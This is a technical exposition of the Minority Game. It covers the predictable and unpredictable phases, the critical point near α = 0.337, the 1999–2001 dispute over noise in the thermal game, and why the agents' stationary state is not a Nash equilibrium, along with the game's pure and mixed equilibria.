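With 101 agents and 101 patterns, α is 1. If all agents used their two tables equally, H and the random part would each be about 50, for a total loss of 101 per round. Learning lowers H to about 15. It also lowers the random part to about 20, because agents who favour one table act less randomly. In this phase, the total loss falls to about 35 as a by-product of the agents making the outcome less predictable.

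When α is large, σ²/N is about 1 − 1/α, which matches the slow rise towards the coin-toss level in the early simulations.

The published simulations agree with these formulas. Challet and colleagues found that the volatility curve matched both simulated games of 64 patterns and direct numerical minimisation of H. Heimel and Coolen simulated 4,000 agents and found the predicted Q and frozen share throughout the phase above the critical point. Their agents update only occasionally, so they used a different, approximate formula for the volatility, which gives about 0.42 at α = 1 instead of 0.35. The predictions for Q, the frozen share and H are therefore less sensitive to the details of the learning process than the prediction for σ².

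### The critical point and the two phases

As α falls, more agents freeze, but the share who switch falls more slowly than α itself. The share is 57 per cent at α = 1, well below the limit, and 41 per cent at α = 0.5. At α = 0.3374 it equals α, so the factor (1 − f/α) is zero, and so is H. For 101 agents this happens at about 34 patterns.

Flat directions also appear at this point. De Martino and Marsili show that learning normally pulls the switching agents' scores back after a disturbance, but that this pull weakens as f approaches α and disappears in at least one direction at the critical point. Marsili and colleagues find that as α approaches the critical value from above, the response to a small lasting disturbance grows in proportion to 1/(α − 0.3374), while H shrinks in proportion to (α − 0.3374)².

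Above the critical point, the starting scores have no lasting effect because H has its minimum at a single point. H, σ² and how often each agent uses each of its tables depend only on the tables themselves. Marsili and Challet found that σ² doesn't depend on the learning rate either, because the switching agents fluctuate independently of one another in this phase.

Below the critical point, the agents can make the average outcome zero after every pattern. No table then has a lasting advantage over another, so no agent freezes. The share of frozen agents therefore jumps from about two thirds to zero at the critical point, as Challet and Marsili had seen in simulations before the exact solution existed.

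How often each agent uses each table is also no longer uniquely determined. Requiring all the averages to be zero gives P equations for N choice biases, so at least N − P independent combinations of biases remain free. With 101 agents and 16 patterns, at least 85 combinations are free.

The starting scores determine these free combinations, as they did in the game without information, where learning could only shift all score gaps together. In the full game, a round with pattern μ shifts the agents' score gaps in proportion to their values of x(μ). The gaps can therefore move in only P directions, one for each pattern, and any initial differences along the other directions remain. The possible end states all have H = 0 but differ in Q, and therefore in volatility. To get a single solution for this phase, Marsili and colleagues selected the state that agents reach when they start with no preference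 between their tables.

The transition depends on the balance between forced actions, which create biases, and free choices, which can cancel them. If each agent's two tables are opposites, nobody has a forced action. Agents who start without preferences then have no bias to remove, and H is zero at every α. Challet and Marsili found that such agents never do better than the coin-toss level in simulations. They have more freedom than agents with ordinary random tables, but they can't learn to coordinate without an initial bias.

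Challet, Marsili and Zhang then added agents with only one table, who therefore had no choice of action. In a game with 256 patterns and 641 agents holding opposite tables, the outcome stayed unpredictable while there were few single-table agents. Once the number of single-table agents passed a critical value, the agents with opposite tables could no longer cancel all the biases, and H became positive.

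### More than two tables

More tables give the agents more ways to cancel the biases, so the critical α rises. Marsili and colleagues solved their equations numerically for agents with S tables and found that the critical α is close to S/2 − 0.66. They suspected that the rule might be exact but could not prove it. In *Generating functional analysis of batch minority games with arbitrary strategy numbers*, Shayeghi and Coolen later calculated the critical values by following the learning process, as Heimel and Coolen had done for two tables, and found that the rule is very close but not exact.

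| Tables per agent | Critical α, calculated | Rule S/2 − 0.6626 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 3 | 0.824 | 0.837 |
| 4 | 1.324 | 1.337 |
| 5 | 1.822 | 1.837 |

With more than two tables, an agent can be partly frozen, dropping some of her tables and switching between the rest. The counting argument still works. An agent who uses k tables has k − 1 free choices, because the frequencies with which she uses them must add up to 1, and at the critical point the total number of free choices equals P. The average number of tables each agent uses is then the critical α plus 1, which is about 1.3 when agents have two tables and 2.8 when they have five.

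At α = 1, agents with two or three tables each leave some predictability, while agents with four or more remove all of it. As long as H is positive, each agent has a reason to consider more tables, because an extra one may exploit the remaining bias better. If everyone does so, the game enters the unpredictable phase, where further tables raise losses back towards the coin-toss level even when learning is slow. Marsili and colleagues compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which individuals overuse a shared resource.

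## How exact is the claim that the agents minimise predictability?

When the patterns are random, the claim is exact for how often agents use each table in the long run, whatever the learning rate. Until they settle into that long-run behaviour, H falls steadily only when learning is very slow, so the claim is not exact for the path they take. Physicists argued about this from 1999 to 2001 because the first derivation assumed learning was free of noise.

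### The dispute over the thermal game

The argument began with *A thermal model for adaptive competition in a market* (Cavagna, Garrahan and colleagues, 1999), which replaced each rule table with a list of D real numbers and each pattern with a random direction in D dimensions, so that agents could make bids of any size. It also introduced the exponential choice rule, with a "temperature" T that is high when the learning rate Γ is low. Cavagna and colleagues simulated a game with D/N = 0.1, which lies in the unpredictable phase. Agents who always used their best list did worse than coin-tossers, but the volatility fell below the coin-toss level over a wide range of temperatures and returned to that level at very high ones. Cavagna and colleagues also wrote equations for the agents' choice probabilities, with randomness from both the information and the choices. They called these equations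 exact but did not solve them.

The solution by Challet, Marsili and Zecchina had no randomness. They defended it in *Comment on: Thermal model for Adaptive Competition in a Market* (2000), pointing out that learning takes a time proportional to D because agents have to test their tables on all D components. They argued that over so many rounds the law of large numbers removes the noise and leaves only a smooth descent of H, and that Γ affects how fast H descends but not where it ends. They made an exception below the critical point, where the descent becomes unstable at low temperatures. They attributed the return to the coin-toss level at high temperatures to simulations that had stopped too early.

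Cavagna, Garrahan and colleagues conceded this last point in *Reply to Comment on "Thermal Model for Adaptive Competition in a Market"* (2000). At a high temperature T, N agents need about N × T rounds to settle, so 10,000 rounds are too few for 100 agents once T reaches 100. In runs of about a million rounds, the volatility stayed low.

Cavagna and colleagues agreed that minimising H describes the predictable phase correctly, but wrote that the method "fails completely" in the other phase. The noise-free equations replace each agent's choice between her two tables with its average. For example, an agent with a choice bias of 0.5 uses one table three times out of four and the other table once, but in the equations she plays a blend of the two in every round. The blend has the right average but misses fluctuations that may be correlated between agents. In simulations at T = 0.32, the noise-free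 equations gave the wrong volatility.

In *Continuous time dynamics of the Thermal Minority Game*, Garrahan, Moro and Sherrington (2000) then derived equations in which the score gaps drift down the slope of H and also receive random kicks, which do not become negligible as the population grows.

### Why the noise does not disappear

In 2001 Marsili and Challet accepted that the noise remains. The change in a table's score over one unit of τ, which is P rounds, shows why.

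1. Each round changes the score by −a(μ)A/P, where a(μ) is the table's action for that pattern. The averages of these changes add up to a steady drift that does not depend on the size of the population.
2. Each change also deviates from its average by about σ/P, because A is typically as large as σ.
3. The deviations in different rounds are independent, so P of them add up to about √P × σ/P = √(σ²/(αN)).

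At α = 1, where σ²/N is 0.35, the random part is about 0.59 per unit of τ, whether there are a hundred agents or a million. The law of large numbers does not remove it, because the individual terms grow in proportion to √N.

Slow learning makes the noise harmless. An agent changes her behaviour noticeably when ΓΔ changes by about 1, which takes about 1/Γ units of τ. Over that time the noise moves Δ by an amount of order 1/√Γ, so it moves ΓΔ by only order √Γ. As Γ approaches zero, her choice probabilities therefore follow the smooth descent more and more closely.

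Marsili and Challet also calculated how much the probabilities fluctuate in the stationary state. For an agent at α = 1 who uses both tables equally often in the long run, their formula gives a choice bias that typically differs from zero at a given moment by about 0.13 if Γ is 0.1, and by about 0.4 if Γ is 1. The collective state is therefore steadier when individuals respond less sharply to their scores. Γ acts like a temperature for the population, although it entered the model as the inverse of each agent's own temperature.

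The strength of the noise in this calculation depends on the average of A² after each pattern, which changes as the agents' choice probabilities change, but Marsili and Challet approximated this average by the constant σ². In simulations with 32 patterns and agents who always used their best table, the measured noise agreed with this value in both phases. Marsili and Challet could not prove in general that the neglected terms vanish in large populations, except in the limit of very slow learning, where the approximation holds trivially.

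### Equal score growth means minimum predictability

The result about long-run frequencies holds without this approximation, as long as the state is stationary, the patterns are random, and agents eventually stop using a table that keeps falling further behind.

All the tables an agent still uses must gain score at the same average rate, and no unused table can gain faster. Otherwise the faster table's lead would grow without limit, and the agent would stop using the slower one.

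To connect this with H, let v be a table's average score growth per unit of τ:

v = −mean over patterns of [a(μ) × (average of A after μ)].

The average of A after each pattern depends only on how often the agents use their tables. The pattern is drawn independently of the scores, so an agent uses a table equally often after every pattern, even if her probabilities fluctuate widely over time. If she shifts a small share ε of her use from table s to table r, H changes by

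2ε(v of table s − v of table r).

If an agent already uses both tables, their rates are equal and a small shift between them has no first-order effect on H. If she doesn't use table r, its rate is no higher than that of the table she uses, so shifting towards r cannot lower H. No small shift by any agent therefore reduces H, and since H has no local minimum above its global minimum, the agents are at the global minimum.

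The earlier example with two patterns shows both cases. When the others' actions average +1 and 0, the minimum is at m = −0.5. The averages of A are then +0.5 and −0.5, so both tables have zero growth. When the others' actions average +3 and 0, the agent freezes at m = −1. The averages of A are then +2 and −1, so her second table gains 0.5 per unit of τ while the first loses 0.5.

The outcome can be predictable at each moment even if H is at its minimum in the long run. In the game without information, suppose two agents both have a bias of +0.5 for a while and then −0.5 for equally long. Their long-run biases are zero, so H is zero too. But the average outcome is +1 during the first period and −1 during the second, so someone who knew the agents' current scores could predict the more likely majority. If we calculate H from the current probabilities instead of the long-run frequencies, we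 get 1 throughout. Marsili and Challet showed that this momentary version of H is guaranteed to fall as the agents learn only in the limit Γ → 0. At higher learning rates it can also rise, and in the unpredictable phase the correlated fluctuations also raise volatility.

The result also depends on the choice rule. Garrahan and colleagues ran their simulations with a rule under which an agent uses her leading table with a fixed probability, however large its lead. If she uses the worse table in 10 per cent of rounds, her choice bias can't go beyond ±0.8, and the same argument shows that the agents minimise H within those narrower limits. More agents reach these limits and freeze, meaning that the same table stays in the lead for good. Fewer are then left to switch, and the critical point, where the share of switching agents equals α, falls from 0.337 to about 0.26. The exponential rule, by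 contrast, leaves the critical value unchanged for every positive Γ.

### A solution that does not use H

Heimel and Coolen had already found a solution without using the predictability H, but it could not settle the dispute about noise, because they averaged over all patterns at each update, which removes the randomness of drawing one pattern at a time.

Coolen and Heimel's *Dynamical Solution of the On-Line Minority Game* (2001) solved the game in which agents update their scores after every round. It gave each round a random duration, which turns the rounds into a continuous-time process without discarding any fluctuations. The resulting uncertainty about timing vanishes as the population grows. The noise comes partly from the random patterns and partly from the agents' choices. Garrahan and colleagues had kept only the part from the choices, while Marsili and Challet had replaced the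 full noise with a long-run average, so both descriptions were approximate.

Coolen and Heimel also explained why the simpler equations had worked. The number of times a pattern appears in a given period is random. The noise-free equations replace this number with its mean, and equations with Gaussian noise keep its mean and variance. In a large population, only the mean and variance affect the representative agent's behaviour. Above the critical point, even the variance has no effect on the long-run frequencies. The noise-free theory therefore gave the correct self-overlap Q, share of frozen agents and H, although it described the learning process incorrectly.

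The formula for σ² is less secure, because it assumes that the agents' choices fluctuate independently. Coolen and Heimel point out that tiny correlations between pairs of agents may still matter when added up over a large population. In simulations the formula is very accurate until just above the critical point, where a small discrepancy appears. Coolen and Heimel could not tell whether this comes from the formula or from simulations that had not settled. The claim that volatility does not depend on Γ in the predictable phase also relies on the assumption of independent fluctuations.

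Coolen noted in *Non-equilibrium statistical mechanics of Minority Games* (2002) that the two sides had also defined the model differently. Using directions instead of tables turned out to matter little. In *Generating functional analysis of minority games with inner product strategy definitions* (2007), Coolen and Shayeghi found that both kinds of game generally have the same phase diagram, except for a version that samples past outcomes linearly, which is always critical.

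"Exact" here has the meaning physicists give it. Coolen considers the dynamical method, unlike the replica method, mathematically sound in principle, but acknowledges the usual open questions about whether the limits and integrals exist. For the game with updates after every round, the most serious step is approximating an integral over all possible histories of the process. The solution for the predictable phase also assumes that the agents settle into a steady state and forget early disturbances. Coolen and Heimel found no sign in simulations that this assumption fails above the critical point.

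### Payoffs that count only winning and losing

If each winner gains one point and each loser loses one, whatever the size of the majority, the scores depend only on the sign of A. All the tables an agent uses must still gain score at the same average rate, but the agents now minimise a quantity other than H.

For a given pattern, let M be the average of A and D its variance around that average. Marsili and Challet treat A as normally distributed, with the same D for every pattern. The agents then minimise the mean, over patterns, of the expected size of the majority,

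average of |A| = √(2D/π) · exp(−M²/2D) + M · erf(M/√(2D)),

where erf is the error function, an S-shaped function similar to tanh. (The printed formula has D where this calculation gives 2D.) In the minimisation D stays fixed, although its value must match the state that the agents reach.

Under both payoff rules, the agents minimise the group's average total loss as if their choices did not affect D. The total loss in a round is A² under linear payoffs and |A| under sign payoffs. Under linear payoffs the average loss is H + D, so treating D as fixed means they minimise H.

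When M is small compared with √D, the average of |A| is close to √(2D/π) × (1 + M²/2D), so the agents again minimise something close to H, the mean of M². Large values of M count for less than they do in H. For example, suppose D is 1, and an agent's first table prescribes +1 for three patterns while her second prescribes −1 for the same three. The others' actions average +1.2 after the first pattern and 0 after the other two. Her choice bias settles at −0.40 under linear payoffs and at about −0.38 under sign payoffs.

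If the agents can make M zero after every pattern, both functions are at their minimum, so the critical α is the same for both within this approximation. With sign payoffs, Marsili and Challet could not rule out that volatility depends on the learning rate above the critical point, but any such dependence in their simulations was very weak.

### Real histories instead of random patterns

The argument about score growth assumed that the pattern is independent of the scores. If the pattern is the true record of the last M winning sides, past outcomes influence both, so an agent may use a table more often after some histories than after others. Some histories may also be more common than others. In the predictable phase, some histories are usually followed by a win for the same side, which makes the histories produced by those wins more frequent.

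Coolen extended the dynamical method to this case in 2005, in *Generating functional analysis of Minority Games with real market histories*. The theory then needs a second equation for the aggregate outcome, in addition to the one for the representative agent. The critical α is the same as with random patterns. Far above it, the theory predicts that the frequency of a typical history differs from the average by about 60 per cent. As α falls towards the critical value, the biases shrink and the histories become equally common. Earlier simulations had found that the uneven frequencies had no effect on the volatility or the share of frozen agents. Coolen's formulas for Q and the frozen share agreed well with simulations of 8,193 agents, although he derived them by assuming that the frequencies are not very uneven.

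Coolen's theory predicts that, below the critical point, all histories are equally common and long-run averages are the same as with random histories. In *Comment on 'Generating functional analysis of Minority Games with real market histories'*, Ho, Man and colleagues objected that real histories are strongly correlated over time in this phase, because the outcomes alternate regularly. Coolen's derivation assumes that such correlations fade in far fewer than N rounds. Ho and colleagues cited large simulations in which real and random histories gave different volatilities.

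The objection applies more to volatility than to predictability. Coolen had allowed for differences in how the game moves from round to round, and volatility depends on those movements as well as on long-run averages. The early simulations by Savit and colleagues used real histories and found no predictability at short memories.

The close match between real and random histories is specific to the standard game. Coolen cites simulations in which the match no longer holds when agents remember histories of different lengths or score their tables by other rules.

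## Why is the stationary state not a Nash equilibrium?

Naive agents do not reach the Nash equilibrium because they overrate the tables they are not using. An agent who still switches keeps going back to her weaker table, although she would earn more by always using the better one. This was true of the two agents who stopped at (0.5, −0.5) in the game without information. In the full game, an agent who chooses between two random tables forgoes at most about 1/8 per round, but this amount does not shrink as the population grows.

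### The error in the score

Kets shows the mistake with a majority of one. Suppose that 51 of 101 agents choose −1 and 50 choose +1. One of the 51 has an idle table that prescribed +1. She loses 1, and the scoring rule credits the idle table with a gain of 1 because +1 won. But if she had used that table, 51 agents would have chosen +1, and she would still have lost 1.

The error has the same size whatever the majority. When an agent moves to the other side, A changes by 2 in the direction that hurts her. The score therefore overrates the idle table by 2 in every round in which it disagrees with the table in use. Random tables disagree on half of the patterns, so the average error is 1 per round. (These figures are payoffs, before the division by P in the scoring rule.)

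A table looks better while the agent isn't using it and worse once she starts. Because she doesn't notice this effect, an agent who switches between two tables sees their scores grow equally fast, even though the table she uses more often is really better.

A player's best response would almost never involve switching between her two tables. Given the others' behaviour, each table has a fixed average payoff, so she should always use the one with the higher payoff unless the two are equal.

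Marsili and colleagues stress that naive agents differ from Nash players in ignoring their own impact, and that agents who learn from experience can still reach a Nash equilibrium if they score their tables correctly. Kets gives a reason why real people might not score correctly. People seem to learn from the payoffs they missed as well as from those they received, but a missed payoff can be hard to work out, and it is easier to assume that the outcome would have been the same had they chosen differently.

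### What an agent could gain

The size of the forgone gain follows from the equations of Challet and colleagues. Suppose an agent switches between two tables that differ on a fraction d of the patterns, and let m be her choice bias. As before, a is her action and B is the sum of the others' actions.

1. Since σ² = H + Σ d(1 − m²), the slope of σ² with respect to her bias is the slope of H minus 2dm.
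2. In the stationary state, the slope of H is zero for a switching agent. The slope of σ² is therefore −2dm.
3. The group loses A² = (a + B)² = 1 + 2aB + B² in a round, and she loses a(a + B) = 1 + aB. Her choice affects only the term aB, which appears twice in the group's loss and once in hers. Her payoff therefore changes at −½ times the slope of σ², which is dm.
4. If the others' behaviour stays the same, her average payoff is a straight line in m. Always using the table she prefers moves her bias by 1 − |m|, so she gains

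d|m|(1 − |m|).

(Challet and colleagues print the relation in step 3 without the factor ½, which does not affect where the equilibria lie.)

With random tables, d is about one half and the gain is |m|(1 − |m|)/2, which has a maximum of 1/8 at |m| = 0.5. We can check the formula with the agent from an earlier example, whose first table really earns 0.6 more per round than her second. She uses the first table in 80 per cent of rounds. In the other 20 per cent she earns 0.6 less per round, which lowers her average over all rounds by 0.12. The formula also gives 0.6 × 0.4/2 = 0.12.

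The distribution of choice biases in the predictable phase tells us how much switching agents forgo on average.

| α | Agents who switch | Their average loss per round | Their average gain from always using the preferred table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3374 (critical) | 34% | 0.34 | 0.084 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 0.43 | 0.084 |
| 1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 76% | 0.67 | 0.085 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 0.90 | 0.078 |

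Near the critical point, an agent who switches between her tables could cut her loss by about a quarter by ignoring one of them. At α = 10 she could cut it by about 9 per cent. The gain disappears only when α is extremely large, because then hardly any agent prefers one of her tables to the other.

Frozen agents have nothing to gain by switching tables. The table they use is better than the other by at least 2d, so with random tables an agent who switched entirely would lose at least 1 more per round. An agent with bias m = 0 neither gains nor loses by switching, since her tables really are equally good. The stationary state is therefore a Nash equilibrium only if every agent's bias is 0, +1 or −1. This practically never happens with random tables, but it does happen if each agent's tables are opposites and no agent starts with a preference, because all biases then stay at zero.

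In the earlier example with two patterns, an agent with two opposite tables settles at m = −0.5, where her average payoff is −0.75. If she always used the second table, her average payoff would rise to −0.5. H would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, but the random part of σ² that comes from her own switching would fall from 0.75 to zero, so the total loss would fall by 0.5. She would receive half of that reduction and the other agents would receive the other half, as step 3 implies for any deviation of this kind.

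The derivation assumes that an agent's choices vary independently of the others'. This is a good approximation in the predictable phase, but below the critical point it requires slow learning. The derivation also assumes random patterns. With real histories, when one side leads by a single agent, an agent who leaves that side changes which side wins, and therefore which patterns everyone sees next. *Effect of detailed information in Minority Game* (2015) notes that most work on agents' own impact avoids this complication by using random patterns.

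### Why one agent among many matters

A natural objection is that one agent in a million can safely ignore her effect on the total, A, and in any single round this is true. Her action contributes only 1 to A, which at α = 1 is typically about 6 with 101 agents and nearly 600 with a million.

But an agent chooses between her tables by their average results over all patterns, and in these averages the other agents' contributions largely cancel. Suppose someone only watches the game and scores a random table. After each pattern, the average of A is typically about √H in size, and the table is as likely to oppose it as to agree with it. Averaged over P patterns, these random gains and losses shrink to about √(H/P). At α = 1, this is 3.9/√101 ≈ 0.39 for 101 agents and 385/1,000 ≈ 0.39 for a million.

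If the observer joins the game and plays the table, her action adds one player to the side she chooses in every round. This lowers her payoff by 1 per round on average, however many others are playing, which is more than twice the typical payoff she could infer from the past outcomes. Challet and colleagues note that ignoring her impact changes a table's score by a relative amount of only about 1/√N in one round, but the effect remains finite after averaging over the patterns.

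Physicists know the same effect from spin glasses, the disordered magnets for which they developed the replica method. Each atom in such a magnet has a spin that points up or down, and the other spins together exert a field on it. A simple way to calculate this field is to use the average directions of the other spins. But those directions already reflect the influence of the spin itself, so part of the calculated field is its own influence coming back. This part always has the same sign as the spin, whereas the contributions of the others vary in sign. Physicists subtract it with a correction called the Onsager reaction term to get the cavity field, which is the field that would exist there if the spin were absent.

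De Martino and Marsili, in *Replica symmetry breaking in the minority game*, make the comparison explicit. The other agents' contributions to A are uncorrelated with an agent's action, but her own contribution is completely correlated with it. The counterpart of the cavity field is B, the sum of the others' actions, but a naive agent responds to A. The comparison is limited because agents in the Minority Game make the error themselves, which changes the state they reach, while a physicist who forgets the correction gets a wrong answer without affecting the magnet.

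"Uncorrelated" is also slightly too strong once the agents have adapted to one another. For an agent who switches between her tables, the combined contribution of the other N − 1 agents to the difference in the tables' scores exactly offsets her own, so it is no larger than hers.

### Is it an approximate equilibrium?

A state is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain more than ε by changing only her own strategy. If agents can choose only between their own two random tables, the stationary state is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε of about 1/8.

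At α = 1 a switching agent loses 0.56 per round on average, and 1/8 is more than a fifth of that. The payoffs of a single round are much larger than 1/8, because they are about as large as σ and grow with the square root of the population. But these wins and losses mostly cancel over time, and an agent's average loss does not grow with the population.

Agents who learn patiently could detect a gain as small as 1/8, even among such large swings. Detecting it takes roughly (8σ)² rounds, which at α = 1 is about 2,200 rounds for 101 agents and 22 million for a million agents. But the time agents need to learn anything about their tables also grows in proportion to the population, and the payoff differences they do respond to are smaller than 1.

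Naive agents reach the kind of state that the theory of traffic and congestion calls a Wardrop equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing her strategy if the aggregate stayed the same. Here, this means that all the tables an agent uses gain score equally fast and no unused table gains faster. *Distributed Algorithm for Robust Wardrop Equilibrium in Uncertain Aggregative Congestion Games* (2026) describes the concept as particularly suitable for large systems in which each participant has a negligible effect.

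A general theorem seems to support using it here. *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues, 2017) proves that every Wardrop equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium, with ε proportional to 1/N. The proof requires a limit on how strongly payoffs respond to the population's average action, and this limit must not rise with N. In the Minority Game the payoff is −aA, and A is N times the average action, so the response grows with N. We can meet the condition by dividing all payoffs by N. The possible gain from deviating is then of order 1/N, as the theorem says, but so is the average loss, so their ratio is unchanged.

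Even if ε were small, the agents' strategies might not be close to a Nash equilibrium. Paccagnan and colleagues prove that they are close only under further conditions, such as strong monotonicity, which makes the equilibrium unique. The equilibrium is not unique in the game without information, where every combination of choice biases that adds up to zero is a Wardrop equilibrium, including many in which the agents lose far more than in the best Nash equilibrium.

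### Tables the agent does not hold

So far the agent could choose only between her own two tables. If she could use any of the 2^P possible tables, the answer would depend on the phase.

In the predictable phase she could gain a great deal by using the best table, which opposes the others' average action after every pattern. According to *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game*, a newcomer who used it would earn the average size of these biases minus 1, where the 1 is again her own impact. If the biases are roughly normally distributed, their average size is √(2H/π). At α = 1 the newcomer would earn about 2.1 per round among 101 agents and about 306 among a million, while the others lose 0.35 on average. Her profit is about a third of σ among 101 agents and about half of σ among a million, so against this wider range of deviations the stationary state is not even an approximate equilibrium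 on the scale of single-round payoffs.

Other agents would react only slightly to the newcomer. In simulations with 101 agents, Challet, Marsili and Zhang added an agent with the best possible table and measured how H changed. The change was close to what they had calculated by assuming that nobody reacted, except near the critical point, where so little predictability is left that one agent can noticeably reduce it.

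Two random tables almost never include anything this good. With 101 patterns, the best table's result, before the newcomer's own impact, is eight times the typical spread of random tables. Challet, Marsili and Zhang estimated how many random tables she would need to make a profit, taking 0.1 as the highest value of H/P in the standard game. She would need more than 750 if she always used the best one, and about 2,400 if she switched between them naively. Her scores would show a profit with as few as nine tables, so over a wide range she would believe she was winning while she lost. They could not test these numbers in simulations because that would require very large populations. The estimate is sensitive to H/P. At α = 1 the exact solution gives about 0.15, and about 130 tables would then be enough if she always used the best.

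The claim that the stationary state is not a Nash equilibrium normally means that an agent could do better by using its own two tables differently. If agents could also switch to tables they do not hold, the distinction between naive agents and Nash players would be less clear. With enough patterns per agent, even agents who each play a best response within their own two tables leave some predictability, which someone with a better table could exploit.

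In the unpredictable phase, if learning is slow, the answer is the same whether the agent can choose from only her own tables or from all 2^P. Since H is zero, A averages zero after every pattern, so the others' actions average the opposite of her own. Her best reply to each pattern is therefore the action she already takes more often. This is the only action available to her where her tables agree, and the one in her preferred table where they differ. Her preferred table is thus the best of all 2^P, and access to the others would not raise her gain above 1/8.

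This holds only for tables that react to the same patterns as everyone else's. Challet, Marsili and Zhang also simulated fast learners with a memory of three rounds and gave one agent a memory of four. She did worse than the others above the critical point, because her tables had twice as many patterns to cover. She did better than them below it, and even made a profit when α was small enough, by exploiting regularities over time that do not show up in three-round histories.

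## Which Nash equilibria does the game have, and how volatile are they?

The game has a great many Nash equilibria, but naive agents do not reach them. Without information patterns, the volatility of these equilibria ranges from almost zero to the level produced by players tossing coins, so we can't infer much about players' losses from the fact that they are in equilibrium. The range is narrower for equilibria that survive small disturbances. These are local minima of volatility, and in them almost every player sticks to one option.

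### Equilibria in pure strategies

Suppose first that there are no patterns and each player picks a side. If N is even, a set of pure strategies is an equilibrium exactly when the players split evenly. Everyone then earns 0, and a player who switched would make their new side larger by two and lose 2, so the equilibrium is strict.

If N is odd, the equilibria are the states with a majority of one. A member of the minority earns 1 and would lose 3 by switching. A member of the majority loses 1 and would still lose 1 by switching, because the other side would become the majority. As Kets notes, these equilibria are therefore not strict. A state with a larger majority is not an equilibrium, because any member of the majority would do better by switching.

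A game with four players has 6 equilibria of this kind, and one with 100 players has about 10²⁹. For odd N, the number of equilibria is twice the number of ways to choose the minority, because either side can be the smaller one. This gives 6 for three players and about 4 × 10²⁹ for 101. All of these equilibria have the lowest possible volatility, which is 0 for even N and 1 for odd N.

### Equilibria in which some players mix

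Marsili and Challet describe a family of equilibria that connects these efficient states with the one in which everyone tosses a coin. In this family, j players always choose +1, another j always choose −1, and the remaining N − 2j toss coins. A fixed player faces opponents whose actions add up, on average, to the opposite of her own. She earns 0 if she stays and −2 if she switches. A coin-tosser faces opponents whose actions average zero, so she loses 1 whatever she does. Nobody can gain, H is zero, and

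σ² = N − 2j.

With 100 players, σ² can therefore take every even value from 0 to 100. If the number of players is odd, at least one of them must toss a coin, so the smallest value is 1.

Four players have 19 equilibria of this form: one in which all toss coins, 12 with one opposed pair, and 6 with two. (The general formula printed in Marsili and Challet's paper counts most of these twice and would give 37.)

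The game also has equilibria outside this family. Suppose k players, called mixers, randomise between the two sides, and let D be the sum of the fixed players' actions.

1. A mixer must be indifferent between the sides, so the others' actions must average zero.
2. For each mixer, the other mixers' biases must therefore add up to −D. This is possible for all of them at once only if they all have the same bias m.
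3. Hence (k − 1)m = −D, or m = −D/(k − 1). This is a genuine mixture only if D is smaller in size than k − 1.

The average outcome is then D + km = m, so H is m² and never exceeds 1. The volatility is

σ² = m² + k(1 − m²) = k − D²/(k − 1).

Each mixer loses 1 per round on average. A fixed player earns |m| if she is on the side the mixers choose less often. The examples below all have 100 players.

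| Always +1 | Always −1 | Mixers | Mixers' bias | Payoff of those always on +1 | σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 49 | 0 | 51 | −0.98 | 0.98 | 3 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 | 0 | 80 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 75 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | none | 100 |

With four players there are 8 more equilibria of this uneven kind, in which one player always makes the same choice and the other three lean towards the opposite choice with a bias of 0.5. They bring the total to 27.

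Kets and Voorneveld prove the corresponding results for any odd number of players and any payoff that falls as a side gets more crowded, if both sides have the same payoff function. All mixers use the same probabilities. With more than one mixer, an equilibrium exists exactly when fewer than (N − 1)/2 players are fixed on each side, and the mixing probability is then unique. No equilibrium has exactly two mixers. In the linear case, this is because N is odd, so two mixers leave an odd number of fixed players. D is then at least 1 in size, and the mixers would need a bias of at least 1.

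When only one player mixes, the others must split evenly between the two sides. She can use any bias, because she ends up in a majority of one whichever side she picks. Varying her bias from −1 to +1 gives a line of equilibria from one pure equilibrium to another. With three players, six such lines join the six pure equilibria into a closed ring. Kets and Voorneveld show that for every odd N these lines link all the pure equilibria into one connected set. Volatility is 1 at every point on these lines.

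The game has asymmetric equilibria, although a theorem by Bottazzi, Devetag and Dosi (2001), in *Adaptive Learning and Emergent Coordination in Minority Games*, seems to rule them out. It states that a set of mixed strategies is an equilibrium only if every player chooses each side with probability one half after every history. Their proof requires each player's best reply to equal the average behaviour of the others, so it finds only the symmetric equilibrium. They acknowledge in a footnote that asymmetric equilibria exist.

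### A single function that captures everyone's incentives

The previous section showed that when a player changes only her own behaviour, her payoff changes by minus half the change in σ². A game is an exact potential game if there is a single function, the potential, whose change equals the player's gain whenever any one player changes her behaviour. The Minority Game with linear payoffs is therefore an exact potential game with potential −σ²/2. This remains true when agents choose between rule tables, as long as the patterns are random.

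The potential depends on the payoffs. If each winner gets one point and each loser none, as in the original game, the potential is the number of winners. A player who moves from a large majority to the minority gains a point and adds one winner. If the majority is larger by only one player, the move changes neither the player's payoff nor the number of winners.

The volatility σ² is the game's potential, and it is linear in each player's own bias. If a small shift does not help a player, no shift does. The Nash equilibria are therefore all the points at which no player can lower σ² by herself. These include saddle points as well as minima, so the game can have equilibria at almost every level of volatility, although the stable ones minimise it.

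Every strict equilibrium is pure, because a player who mixes is indifferent between the options and loses nothing by changing. A strict equilibrium is also a local minimum of σ², since any small disturbance moves some players away from their best option. In the game without patterns, an equilibrium with two or more mixing players is a saddle point of σ², like the state (0, 0) in the game with two agents. Two mixing players could lower σ² by shifting their biases in opposite directions, but neither can lower it alone.

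We can see what happens after a disturbance with the replicator dynamics, a standard model from evolutionary game theory. It replaces each player with a large population whose members always choose the same side. Members from the different populations meet at random to play the game, and those who earn more than their population's average leave more offspring. If m is the average action in one of these populations, then

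dm/dt = −½(1 − m²) ∂σ²/∂m.

This is the equation for slow naive learning with σ² in place of H, apart from the speed Γ. Volatility therefore falls until the process reaches an equilibrium or another resting point. Marsili and colleagues also found this for agents with rule tables.

Kets and Voorneveld use the potential to prove which resting points are stable when N is odd. The connected set of equilibria with at most one mixer attracts every state close enough to it, and every equilibrium with more mixers is unstable. The process can still end at an unstable equilibrium from special starting points. For example, if all populations start with exactly the same bias, they stay equal and end up choosing each option with probability 1/2.

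### Equilibria with rule tables

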